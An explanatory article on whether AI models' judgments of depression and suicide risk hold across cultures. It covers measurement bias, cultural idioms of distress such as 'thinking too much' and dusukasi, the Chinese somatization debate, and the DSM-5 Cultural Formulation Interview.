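# Testing whether AI models' judgments of distress are valid across cultures

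## What does it mean for a model's judgment of distress to be valid across cultures?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how a person is doing from what they have written. A distress judgment is an output about a person's mental state, such as a depression score, a suicide-risk level or a decision to send the conversation to a human reviewer.

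Communities express distress with different symptoms and metaphors, and they leave different things unsaid, so the same score may reflect different states in a student in Boston and a farmer in northern Uganda. A model's judgments of distress are valid across cultures if they reflect the same attribute in each group, and if people in the same state get the same score on average regardless of their group. Most of the concepts for studying this problem come from cross-cultural psychologists, who worked on it with questionnaires long before language models existed.

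### What models judge, and where

Severity is the most common target. Clinicians often measure depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), nine questions about the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27 in total, with 10 as the usual screening threshold. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict that total from a user's first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health chatbot. For 422 users held out of the training data, the predictions missed the true total by about 4 points on average. The researchers all work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and want to track depression in users who never fill in a form.

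Suicide risk is a separate judgment, and companies already act on automated assessments of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring flags a conversation about self-harm, trained staff review it, and if they are also concerned, the contact receives a short notice. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* lists the feature as available in most countries and cautions that a notice may not match what the person is going through. Anthropic runs a small classifier on Claude.ai conversations to detect the same kind of risk.

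Recognising distress is also different from judging that someone needs a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to point users to help. Finally, estimating wellbeing is a goal for social scientists more than for clinics. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) had four models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries and found systematic errors in poorer countries with little online presence.

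Errors in any of these judgments can be hard to undo. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) describes a model that misreads a local expression of grief as psychosis. If a clinician accepts the label, the patient may get the wrong medication or be hospitalized unnecessarily.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Depression severity is a construct, an attribute that a measure is meant to capture but nobody can observe directly. Every score is therefore an inference from answers, words or behaviour.

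Reliability is how consistent the scores are. The same person in the same state should get the same result again, and the items of a scale should agree with one another. Accuracy is how well a model's judgments agree with a reference label, the answer they are scored against. That label may come from a questionnaire, a clinician, readers from the community or a later outcome. Validity, the hardest of the three to establish, is the extent to which a score reflects the construct and supports the use someone makes of it.

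A model's ratings can be consistent without being accurate. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", which each scored eight symptoms in 189 English interviews. The raters were very consistent across symptoms (median Cronbach's alpha 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), but more consistent raters were hardly more accurate (correlation 0.02). Lin's explanation is that a model can base all its symptom scores on one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right.

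Models with similar accuracy can differ in whom they flag for help. Accuracy is often measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who screened positive on the questionnaire gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Two of Lin's models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly the same AUC in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). Among 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, the first would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80 and miss one. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero, which may rank people well but whose offset changes who is above the cutoff. The models Lin tested were small, up to about 21 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

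The cross-cultural worry is that a model's scores may be off by different amounts in different groups. Suppose a model scores two groups of equal size on the PHQ-9 scale, and every score is 2 points above the person's true severity in group A and 2 points below it in group B. The model is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same number every time, and it ranks everyone correctly within each group. The errors cancel, so the average error over all users is zero, and the typical miss of 2 points is half that of the model for Ash. But if the model flags everyone who scores 10 or more, it flags people in group A from a true severity of 8 and people in group B only from 12. If one person in each group has a true severity of 10, they receive scores of 12 and 8, and only the person in group A gets an offer of help. This is called a threshold shift, which means that people in one group must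 be more distressed than people in the other to get the same rating.

A model can also fail to rank people correctly by distress. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier work by Rai and colleagues on Facebook posts, in which the scores from a model trained on White users correlated with depression at 0.39 among White users and 0.13 among Black users. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the scores carried little information about depression among Black users.

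### From a person's state to a score

A person in some state writes something, the model scores the writing for distress, and an evaluator compares the score with a reference label. Culture can affect the person's state and each of these steps.

Grammar alone can change how distress shows in a person's words. In English, frequent use of "I" and "me" is a well-known marker of depression, but it contributed little to detection in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, a study of users of the Chinese platform Weibo. The paper points out that depressed users often leave out the subject of the sentence, and that Chinese speakers also use first-person pronouns to express closeness to the listener. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between these pronouns and severity in Korean, another language whose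 speakers often drop "I". Its participants all had a bipolar diagnosis, which may also have weakened the marker. A model that relied on English pronoun habits would tend to underestimate distress in both languages.

The next link, from the writing to the score, is also difficult for human readers. Lin describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about them. To isolate this link in a model, researchers keep the content fixed and change only the language. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses paired English and Chinese inputs. Such comparisons need care because scores also change for reasons unrelated to culture. When Lin reversed the order of the answer letters in the prompt, the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and translation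 changes much more of the prompt than that.

The reference label is itself an indirect measure of the person's state. If people in one group rarely admit to low mood on a form, their questionnaire totals will be too low. A model trained on those totals will learn to underestimate the group's distress, and an evaluator who uses the same questionnaire will find excellent agreement. A better model that detected the distress in the writing would appear less accurate. Labels are imperfect even among the users of one app. Tieleman and colleagues had a second model audit 750 conversations, and it found passages that contradicted the user's PHQ-9 score in 10.1% of them, rising to 33.3% among users with minimal scores. Such errors make a comparison between cultures less precise if they are equally common everywhere, but they bias it if they tend in one direction in one culture.

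### Construct, method and item bias

van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, define bias as a difference in scores that does not correspond to a difference in the underlying attribute. It is systematic, so a larger sample does not remove it. They sort it by where it arises: in the construct, the method or the single item.

Construct bias occurs when the attribute being measured is not the same in both groups. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) gives the example of depressed outpatients in China, who named bodily symptoms as their main complaints, while Australian patients more often stressed low mood and anxious thoughts. A model that scores depression by looking for sadness covers the Australian presentation better. The paper also cites research on wellbeing in which North Americans tended to tie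 happiness to personal achievement and East Asians to good relations with others, so a single method of estimating life satisfaction may weigh the wrong things for one of these groups.

Method bias comes from the way a study samples people, words its response options or collects its answers. It usually affects all items at once and so shifts a group's average score. In one mental health survey that van de Vijver and Tanzer cite, Mexican respondents were more likely than Anglo-Americans to agree with statements and to give socially desirable answers. When the items are complaints, agreeing raises the total score, while trying to make a good impression lowers it. Without further data, nobody can tell how much of a gap between the groups reflects distress. If these totals serve as reference labels, they also distort the model's measured accuracy.

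Item bias, also known as differential item functioning (DIF), is a narrower problem in which people from two groups answer one item differently despite having the same level of the construct. *Communication about distress and well-being* (White, Fay and colleagues, 2022) discusses an American depression scale that researchers translated into Luo for use in northern Uganda. One item asks about being unable to "shake off the blues". A literal translation makes little sense, and a free one may describe a different feeling. For a model, the equivalent of an item is a single cue, such as a phrase or symptom that raises the score in one group even though it means something milder there.

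The kinds of bias call for different remedies. Analysts can find a biased item by matching people on their total scores and comparing their answers to that item, but this check fails when the totals themselves are distorted. Analysts can correct a constant offset once they know its size, just as they would convert kelvins to degrees Celsius by subtracting 273. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that the size is rarely known in cross-cultural work. Psychologists have developed formal tests of measurement invariance to find out whether an offset exists. Construct bias is worse because no conversion can account for symptoms that the measure never covered.

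Bias also depends on which groups are compared. An instrument may be biased when it is used to compare Germans with Japanese people but not Germans with Danes. A developer who has shown that a model's scores are comparable between the United States and Australia has therefore learned very little about whether scores from Nepal are comparable too.

### Outside categories and the category fallacy

An older disagreement between "etic" and "emic" researchers underlies the idea of construct bias. Etic researchers treat constructs such as depression as universal and measure them everywhere with comparable tools, while emic researchers study each culture in its own terms and build their measures from local concepts.

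In 1977, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman named the main danger of the etic approach the category fallacy, which is assuming that a category from one culture, such as a psychiatric syndrome, applies in another. The mistake is easier to see when a non-Western category is applied in the West. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has a glossary of cultural concepts of distress, meaning the ways cultural groups experience, understand and communicate suffering. It includes *khyal cap*, or "wind attacks", from Cambodia. If someone translated a list of its symptoms, such as dizziness and a racing heart, and handed it out in Ohio, many people would tick several boxes. Few psychiatrists would conclude that wind attacks are widespread but undiagnosed in Ohio, yet many surveys that apply Western categories elsewhere rely on the same kind of inference.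 Language models make the fallacy easy to commit, because they will produce a PHQ-9 total for almost any text in any language when prompted for one.

Distress has some things in common across cultures. Kirmayer (2001), in *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety*, noted that research had found bodily symptoms everywhere, and so rejected the popular claim that people outside the West are especially prone to express distress through the body. The emic approach also has a drawback. He and van de Vijver observe that if each culture has its own instrument, nobody can compare the scores numerically. A company whose product runs in most countries then cannot set a common threshold.

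Many researchers compromise. White and colleagues describe a Nepali version of the PHQ-9 whose developers asked mental health professionals and people with experience of distress to review each item. The developers also added questions about local idioms of distress, which are a community's shared ways of expressing suffering. Nepali has no word for depression, so they relied on a phrase that literally means "heart-mind pain", which they proposed was similar to depression. Even with a good translation, researchers need data to establish how similar the two are.

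### What stands in for culture

Studies of models seldom measure culture directly. They use a simpler proxy, such as country in the life-satisfaction study, language in the English and Chinese pairs, race in the Facebook data, or online community in the work on Weibo.

Language is the most common proxy for culture because every text has one, but it is crude. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who have different beliefs about health and access to different clinics. Models do not reliably infer this missing context. In *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge emotions across cultures, naming the country in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21% for Hindi but only 1% for Spanish.

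When studies compare countries, the national samples usually differ in schooling, income and internet access as well as in culture, so a gap in scores has several possible causes. Comparing racial groups can reveal differences that comparisons by country and language miss, as the Facebook result suggests, but people of the same race may have little else in common. An online community includes only people who choose to post there, and Weibo's users are a poor sample of China's population.

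The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) warns that all such proxies can make a culture look fixed and uniform and can reinforce stereotypes, and it urges researchers to justify the one they choose. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats them as incomplete but useful within limits. For distress judgments, it is sensible to look for differences within each group as well as between groups. If a model validated "in Spanish" gives different scores to equally depressed people in Madrid and Oaxaca, it may still be unsafe to use in one of the two places.

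## How do expressions of distress differ between cultures?

Anthropologists usually study distress one community at a time, and they examine how people talk about suffering as closely as what causes it. In 1981 the anthropologist Mark Nichter, who had done fieldwork with women in South India, proposed "idioms of distress" as a research subject in its own right. His later definition includes how people experience distress as well as how they express it. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) stresses that an idiom differs from a diagnosis. An idiom can express a community's anxiety or a protest against injustice, and the person who uses it may have no disorder.

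### From culture-bound syndromes to cultural concepts of distress

Psychiatrists used to classify unfamiliar forms of distress as "culture-bound syndromes", disorders that supposedly occurred in only one society. The fourth edition of the DSM (1994) included a glossary of them. The label fitted the evidence poorly. *Cultural Concepts of Distress*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, notes that many of these conditions share symptoms with conditions that go by other names elsewhere. Researchers once thought anorexia nervosa was peculiar to the West, but it has since turned up in other societies. The label also implied that culture shaped only the unfamiliar disorders, whereas Ryder, Zhao and Chentsova-Dutton (2017), in *Disordered Mood in Cultural-Historical Context*, argue that diagnostic manuals are themselves cultural products. If a manual requires low mood or loss of pleasure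 for a diagnosis of depression, these symptoms will always appear central to depression, because everyone diagnosed will have at least one of them.

In 2013, the DSM-5 replaced the term "culture-bound syndrome" with "cultural concepts of distress", which covers syndromes, idioms and explanations. A cultural syndrome is a cluster of symptoms that people in a community recognise as belonging together, such as *susto*, an illness that many Latin Americans trace to a severe fright. An idiom is a shared way of expressing distress, such as "I feel blue" in the United States, and need not correspond to any such cluster. A cultural explanation is a locally accepted cause of symptoms or distress. In some communities, people believe that another person's envy can bring on headaches, fever or crying.

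The same term can both express distress and explain it. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) gives the example of *khyal cap*, the Cambodian "wind attacks", which people use to talk about suffering and to explain it. The DSM-5 likewise lists *kufungisisa*, a Shona term from Zimbabwe for thinking too much, as both an idiom of distress and a cause, according to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*. A glossary that gives each term only one psychiatric translation therefore loses information. A woman who writes that she has been thinking too much may be reporting a symptom, naming an illness or explaining why her head hurts.

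Concepts of distress can also spread from one culture to another. In 1869 the American neurologist George Beard described neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion, with more than 50 symptoms, including poor appetite, insomnia and sick headaches. Western psychiatrists later abandoned the diagnosis, while doctors in China adopted it and found similar conditions in traditional Chinese medicine. The DSM-5 now lists its Chinese form, *shenjing shuairuo*, as a cultural concept of distress, although the idea came from the United States.

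### What people mean by particular idioms

"Thinking too much" is the most widely documented idiom of distress. Kaiser and colleagues reviewed 138 publications about it, 60 of them from Africa and 41 from Southeast Asia. People compared the experience to a film reel or a cassette going round and round. They often reported bodily effects, especially poor sleep, headaches and loss of appetite. The content of the thoughts varied. People in Ghana and Nicaragua described an accumulation of troubles, people in Haiti described a fixation on a single problem, and many Cambodians returned to memories of the Pol Pot years.

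"Thinking too much" is a more serious complaint in some cultures than in others. In English, "I've been thinking too much" sounds mild. Among Vietnamese refugees in the United States, it was a serious complaint because it implied that a person had lost the inner harmony the community valued. Some Southeast Asian Buddhist communities saw it as a sign of spiritual weakness. Elsewhere it carried less stigma than other names for mental illness, which could make it easier to admit.

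Women in rural Mali use a set of linked idioms of distress that differ in severity. Lasater, Beebe and colleagues (2018), in *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries*, asked pregnant women, new mothers and local health workers to list the problems women faced, then explored the terms in 30 longer interviews and in group discussions. Participants described a progression in which difficulties such as poverty and marital conflict (*gèlèya*) lead to pain (*tôôrô*), then worry (*hamin*), and finally a crying heart (*dusukasi*).

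Each term also covers a range of severity. A woman has small *hamin* when she is short of money for ingredients on her day to cook, and it may pass once her turn is over. Big *hamin* brings constant rumination and withdrawal, and one participant likened it to being stuck between two rocks. Similarly, a woman can "feel" *dusukasi* as ordinary sadness after a bad day, or "have" it as a lasting condition with exhaustion, isolation and trouble concentrating. A reader can't tell which she means from the word alone, and needs to know how long it has lasted and whether she can still work. Some signs would never appear in a written message. For example, people in the study recognised *hamin* partly by a greeting that was too short.

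Lasater and colleagues studied one ethnic group in one district, and their interviews were translated from Bambara into French and then English, which may have changed some of the meaning. But talk of the heart is common well beyond Mali. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, a scoping review, found that people of South Asian descent described depression in terms of the heart. Someone unfamiliar with this usage could mistake it for a cardiac complaint.

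Other idioms centre on a terrible event. Speakers of Khoekhoegowab, a southern African language, say that such an event has entered a person and remains standing inside. *Still Standing Inside* (Claudius, Shino and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 16 speakers in Namibia, who described recurring memories and suffering of body and mind together. The recurring memories resemble a core symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but the speakers also emphasised prayer, acceptance and how neighbours can ease or worsen the distress, none of which a symptom checklist covers. The paper also describes *cen* in Uganda, a haunting by the spirits of people who died in the civil war. Children with *cen* report nightmares, headaches, violent images and voices. Researchers have linked it to PTSD and severe depression, and communities respond to it with shared rituals.

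*Ataque de nervios*, which the DSM-5 lists for people of Latino descent, is an episode of intense upset in which a person feels out of control and may shout, cry, tremble or faint. It can look like a panic attack, but it often follows a distressing event in the family, whereas panic attacks can come without any trigger. *Hwa-byung* is a Korean term for an illness of suppressed anger. Consistent with this, Ryder and colleagues cite research in which Korean migrant women in the United States emphasised having to hide their negative feelings about others. Cork and colleagues describe a treatment for *hwa-byung* that used music, drama and group therapy to release *hahn*, a related form of sorrow or regret.

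Some communities have no agreed name for milder distress. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* (Horn, Sesay and colleagues, 2020) collected 30 signs of distress from 75 interviews and asked people with local knowledge to group and name them. Only one consistent category emerged, *crase*, which referred to psychosis but also covered many other signs. For mild and moderate problems, people used overlapping terms without any consensus, so a researcher would not find a single agreed word for depression.

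### How closely idioms match diagnoses

The evidence that idioms overlap with disorders is broad but uneven. In the studies Kaiser and colleagues reviewed, researchers most often likened "thinking too much" to depression, anxiety, PTSD or general distress. Most made the comparison because the descriptions were similar, and about a fifth of those who named a diagnosis gave no reason for it.

Better evidence comes from studies that measured both local expressions of distress and psychiatric symptoms. In more than one country, people who reported "thinking too much" scored higher on depression and anxiety questionnaires. In Afghanistan, "thinking too much" grouped statistically with hopelessness, sadness and irritability on a locally developed checklist. Among Cambodians, it was one of the best items for distinguishing three levels of PTSD severity. In Sri Lanka, local idioms of distress predicted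 how well people functioned even after researchers controlled for scores on a PTSD scale and a depression inventory, so the idioms captured information that the standard measures missed.

These results support treating the idiom as a sign of possible distress, but not translating it as "depression". When researchers read out short descriptions of fictional people, participants in some studies applied the phrase to people with depression, in others to people with schizophrenia, and in others to people they thought had problems but no illness. Okello and colleagues noted that the rumination people described in Uganda, unlike rumination in clinical depression, did not centre on sadness or loss of pleasure. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the idiom is neither a synonym for a disorder nor a single syndrome, even within one culture.

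The evidence that *dusukasi* resembles depression is weaker. It comes from what participants said, because Lasater and colleagues did not compare *dusukasi* with a diagnostic interview or a questionnaire. *Cen* and the Khoekhoegowab idiom are plausibly connected to trauma, but 16 interviews cannot establish how many people who use the Khoekhoegowab idiom would meet the criteria for PTSD.

Forcing a local term for distress to match a psychiatric diagnosis can itself do harm. Kaiser and colleagues describe how humanitarian organisations in Liberia treated a syndrome known locally as Open Mole as a form of PTSD, largely because PTSD fitted their medical outlook. In doing so, the organisations dismissed the stories of loss that people had used the term Open Mole to tell.

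### Do some cultures express depression through the body?

The longest-running debate in this field began with Arthur Kleinman's work in China around 1980, when doctors often diagnosed neurasthenia but rarely depression. Of the 100 consecutive neurasthenia patients Kleinman studied, 87 met American criteria for some form of depression. Their main complaints were headaches (90%), insomnia (78%) and dizziness (73%), and only 9% gave depressed mood as a main complaint.

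Others generalised this into "Chinese somatization", the idea that Chinese patients express depression through bodily symptoms and Western patients through psychological ones. According to Ryder and colleagues, almost two decades passed before anyone directly compared the two groups. Until then, researchers had compared their Chinese findings with the standard but mistaken view that Western depression is mostly psychological.

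A 1999 study by Simon and colleagues covered 1,146 patients in 14 countries. Among patients with major depression, the share who came to the doctor with mainly bodily complaints was 87% in Shanghai, 95% in Ankara and 45% in Paris, the lowest of the Western sites. The overall balance of bodily and psychological symptoms was similar everywhere. Patients were more likely to come with mainly bodily complaints at walk-in clinics than where they had a regular doctor, and the researchers thought this explained the variation better than culture did.

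Direct comparisons have found cultural differences in which symptoms patients emphasize. When Parker and colleagues asked depressed outpatients for their main complaint in 2001, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients named a bodily symptom, compared with 13% of Australians of European descent. When given a checklist, however, both groups reported bodily and psychological symptoms.

Ryder and colleagues (2008) tested whether the way patients were asked about their symptoms affected what they reported. They recruited 175 Han Chinese outpatients in Changsha and 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto. To avoid relying on a single culture's definition, the study included patients with at least one core symptom of depression or neurasthenia under an American, international or Chinese diagnostic system. Patients first explained in their own words why they had come, then had a structured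 interview. They also completed a questionnaire.

| Method of asking | Bodily symptoms | Psychological symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Chinese patients reported more, but the gap shrank markedly after adjustment for demographics | Canadian patients reported more |
| Structured interview | Chinese patients reported more | Canadian patients reported more |
| Questionnaire | No difference | Canadian patients reported more |

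The Chinese patients had no more difficulty than the Canadians in identifying or describing their emotions, but they tended to pay more attention to external events than to inner states. This tendency statistically accounted for part of their emphasis on the body. Because the two groups differed more, and more consistently, in psychological symptoms than in bodily ones, some researchers now argue that "Western psychologization" is the more unusual pattern and the one that needs explaining.

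The same data show another pattern when analysed symptom by symptom. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, tested the interview items for differential item functioning, after adjusting for each group's total for that type of symptom. The Chinese patients reported fewer psychological symptoms overall, but they scored high on depressed mood and suppressed emotions relative to that lower total. When asked the open question, they mentioned depressed mood about as often as the Canadians did, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that Chinese patients avoid the subject.

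Some bodily symptoms were more common in Toronto. Weight gain affected 16% of the Canadian patients and 2% of the Chinese patients, and oversleeping affected 18% and 6%. Most scales of bodily symptoms leave these out because they are the opposites of the usual weight loss and insomnia. A claim that one culture expresses distress more through the body therefore depends on which bodily symptoms the researcher counts.

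Differences in how patients reached the two clinics may explain some of the gap. Patients in Changsha mostly referred themselves to a clinic for "neurosis", whereas family doctors in Toronto referred patients to a clinic for depression and were supposed to check that depression was the main problem. The Toronto patients had therefore probably already talked about their mood with a doctor. Dere and colleagues also note that Changsha is a modern city, so a comparison with rural China could show larger differences.

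Patterns of expression also change over time. Ryder and colleagues report that Chinese doctors have steadily come to use the label "depression" more, and that patients' symptoms may have changed along with it. A 1993 survey of seven Chinese regions found that 0.05% of people had any mood disorder, while studies from 2001 to 2010 gave a pooled estimate of 1.6%. The surveys used different methods, so nobody knows how much of the increase reflects more distress, more willingness to report it or better detection. The age of a language model's training text could matter, since a rule about Chinese patients from a 1980s paper may describe today's patients badly.

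The symptoms people report also depend on how they are questioned. In a study in rural Bangladesh, *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, Selim (2010) read villagers a description of a depressed person. Hardly anyone knew *bishonnota*, the literal translation of "depression" that an earlier survey had used. They called the condition *chinta rog*, or worry illness, and described bodily symptoms. They mentioned sadness when Selim asked further. Their first answers alone would have suggested that they did not connect the condition with sadness. A model that rates distress from a person's opening message could make a similar mistake, while clinicians have interviews designed to draw out more than the first answer.

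### What standard criteria for depression leave out

Researchers can also start from local descriptions of distress and check how much of them the diagnostic criteria cover. *How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 138 qualitative studies covering 77 nationalities or ethnic groups. Of the 15 features that came up most often, only seven are in the DSM-5 criteria for major depression.

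*Adolescent perspectives on depression as a disease of loneliness*, a study from urban Nepal, reports the review's figures for non-Western populations. Depressed mood appeared in 68%, and fatigue and sleep problems in 63% each, so the standard description of depression is partly right almost everywhere. Social isolation or loneliness (52%), crying a lot (46%), headaches (45%) and thinking too much (39%) are not DSM-5 criteria for depression, but all were more frequent than loss of interest (38%), which is one of the DSM-5's two core symptoms. In the Nepali study itself, loneliness was the most common feature.

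Haroz and colleagues also found that people seldom mentioned poor concentration or being slowed down or agitated, though two of the nine PHQ-9 questions ask about these symptoms. People may have such symptoms without volunteering them, or may describe them in other terms. Caregivers in Uganda, for example, told researchers that thinking too much led to poor concentration. The Haroz review counted how often features came up in studies, not how many depressed people have them, so its percentages cannot serve as weights for a new scale.

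Some of the omissions may have little to do with the West. *Clinical research updates* (Kyriakopoulos, Metaxa and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 884 depressed adolescents and young adults in 16 countries. Only five of the ten most cited features were diagnostic criteria, and the others included withdrawal, loneliness and anger. If loneliness is prominent among young people in general, a measure that omits it is incomplete in every country, but the omission will distort comparisons more where people describe depression mainly as loneliness.

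### Suicide risk

Differences in how people express depression do not apply directly to suicide, because a person can be severely depressed without wanting to die, or become suicidal after a public humiliation with few symptoms of depression. The main attempt to organise cultural differences in suicide is a model that Chu, Goldblum, Floyd and Bongar published in 2010, based on research on ethnic and sexual minorities in the United States. They argue that culture affects which stresses lead to suicide, what those stresses and suicide mean to people, and how people express suicidal thoughts and intentions.

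Their model groups the risk factors under four headings. Minority stress includes discrimination and the strain of adapting to a dominant culture. Social discord is conflict with, or alienation from, one's family or community. Cultural sanctions are a community's views on whether suicide is ever acceptable, for what reasons, and how shameful it is. Idioms of distress, in this model, cover whether and how people reveal that they are suicidal. The model is useful for deciding what to ask about, but it has no weights for combining the answers into a risk score, and findings on American minorities may not apply to rural Mali.

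There is fairly direct evidence, at least for adolescents, that the stresses linked to distress differ between cultures. Ryder and colleagues cite research in which poor school results were more strongly associated with depression among Chinese adolescents than among American ones, and other studies in which poor results predicted suicidal thoughts in Chinese samples. Conflict with other people appears to be the main stressor for Western adolescents. A reader who treats a message about a failed exam as ordinary disappointment may therefore miss more risk among Chinese adolescents than among American ones. The women in Mali talked about husbands who withheld money, rival co-wives and having no say over their own work.

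Cultural beliefs about whether suicide is acceptable can affect both a person's decision and their willingness to talk about it. One person may believe that their death would spare the family shame, while another holds back because of a religious prohibition or a duty to their children. A prohibition could both protect people and make them hide suicidal thoughts, so a low rate of reported suicidal thoughts may reflect low risk or a strong taboo.

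Several communities in Kaiser and colleagues' review discourage talk about personal troubles. Vietnamese refugees admired calm in adversity. Some Southeast Asian Buddhists held that everyone suffers, so people should not speak of their own problems. Sudanese refugees urged one another to put bad news out of mind, since "you can die of thinking". These norms apply to troubles in general, and it is an inference that they also suppress talk of suicide. Any such effect is not universal, since suicidal thoughts came up in 44% of the non-Western populations in Haroz and colleagues' review. Still, when someone from such a community does not mention suicide, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same silence from a person who talks freely about everything else.

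Even when people disclose distress, their wording can be hard to interpret. A pregnant woman in Mali described mothers who tell their children that they are going to go, and that this is better than the children being shown a grave. Lasater and colleagues cite her words as evidence that *dusukasi* can end in death or suicide. Out of context, the same words could also mean that a mother plans to leave an unbearable marriage to stay alive.

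The evidence linking idioms to suicide is mainly such testimony. In 14 of the studies that Kaiser and colleagues reviewed, people believed that thinking too much could lead to death, including by suicide, and participants in Mali believed the same of *dusukasi*. These beliefs are a good reason to ask a person who uses the idiom about suicide, but finding out how often people who use it later attempt suicide would require studies that follow them over time.

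## How do clinicians find out what distress means to a patient?

A clinician who hears an unfamiliar complaint can ask the patient what it means. The best-known tool for this is the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI), a set of open questions in the DSM-5 about how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it and what help they want. It is meant for every patient, not only migrants and minorities, because everyone has beliefs about what causes their problems.

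### From an outline to an interview

The fourth edition of the DSM had only an Outline for Cultural Formulation, which listed topics for the clinician to consider: the patient's cultural identity, explanation of the illness, social surroundings and relationship with the clinician, and what these implied for diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians had to make up their own questions and had little guidance on which patients would benefit. *Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview* (Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2017) describes how a DSM-5 working group turned the outline into a scripted interview, drawing on earlier interviews from several countries.

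The core interview now has 16 questions in four parts.

| Part | Some of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | What brings you here? How would you describe the problem to your family or friends? What troubles you most about it? |
| Cause, context and support | Why do you think this is happening to you? What do people close to you think? What makes it better or worse? Which parts of your background matter most to you, and do they affect the problem? |
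| Coping and past help | What have you tried yourself? Where have you looked for help, and what got in the way? |
| Help wanted now | What would help you most? What do others suggest? Do you worry that we may misunderstand each other because of our backgrounds? |

In an informant version, the clinician asks a relative or friend similar questions. Twelve supplementary modules explore in more depth topics such as religion, social networks and the patient's explanation of the illness, or adapt the interview to groups such as refugees, children and older adults.

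### How the answers can change an assessment

In an invented case, a 45-year-old man from Zimbabwe who drives a delivery van in Leeds tells a nurse that he has headaches, sleeps badly and has been thinking too much. He scores 8 on the PHQ-9, below the usual threshold of 10. All his points come from poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, with none for low mood or thoughts of death. The nurse suspects that his early shifts are the cause and is about to advise him on sleep.

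She then goes through the CFI. He says he would tell his brother he has *kufungisisa*, the Shona term for thinking too much, and that the thinking causes the headaches. He is most troubled by losing his overtime in the spring and no longer being able to send money to his parents. He has stopped going to church because people there ask after the family. When the nurse asks what would help, he answers that everyone would manage better without him. The CFI's core questions do not mention suicide, so she has to ask about it directly. He admits he has thought of ending his life, which means he needs urgent care, not just routine help with sleep.

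She might have been reassured if he had said that the thinking began ten days ago, when his daughter applied for a visa, and that it stops when he is with friends. The PHQ-9 total and the word *kufungisisa* would have been the same.

The nurse ends up with an account rather than a score, because the CFI has no scoring key and its questions have no right answers or agreed weights. Two equally depressed people may give entirely different explanations, and someone with an elaborate explanation is not necessarily more ill than someone with none. In the last step of the outline, as *Cultural Formulation* describes it, the clinician summarises what the information implies for diagnosis and care. Researchers could code and count the answers, but this would create a new measure that they would need to validate like any other.

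### The international field trial

Lewis-Fernández and colleagues tested a 14-question pilot version of the CFI in 2011 and 2012 at 11 outpatient sites in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. After two hours of training, 75 clinicians used it to interview 318 patients they had not met before, then made their usual diagnostic assessment. Patients and clinicians then rated the interview from −2 to +2.

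Patients rated the CFI at about 1.3 for feasibility, acceptability and usefulness. Clinicians rated it lower, at 0.98 for acceptability, 0.93 for usefulness and 0.75 for feasibility. They complained that the questions seemed jumbled, came too early in the consultation and took too long. On average, the CFI took 23 minutes of a 54-minute intake. With practice, the average time fell by about four minutes after a clinician's first interview, and feasibility ratings rose from 0.59 at the first interview to 0.96 at the sixth and later ones. The working group then reworded and reordered the questions, merged four into two, and added one about cultural identity and three about the patient's social network.

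These results show that people were willing to use the interview and mostly liked it, but not that it made any judgment more accurate. The working group that wrote the CFI also designed the trial and chose sites where its own members worked, so interest in culture at those sites was probably above average. In answers to individual questions, clinicians expressed some doubt about whether the CFI helped clarify diagnosis and severity.

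Patients' answers to the trial's feasibility and acceptability items also had very low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.18 and 0.17). The researchers dropped one negatively worded item from each set, citing earlier evidence that people in different cultures respond differently to negative wording. This raised the alphas to only 0.45 and 0.48, so the patients' ratings on these two scales are rough.

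### Does the interview change diagnoses?

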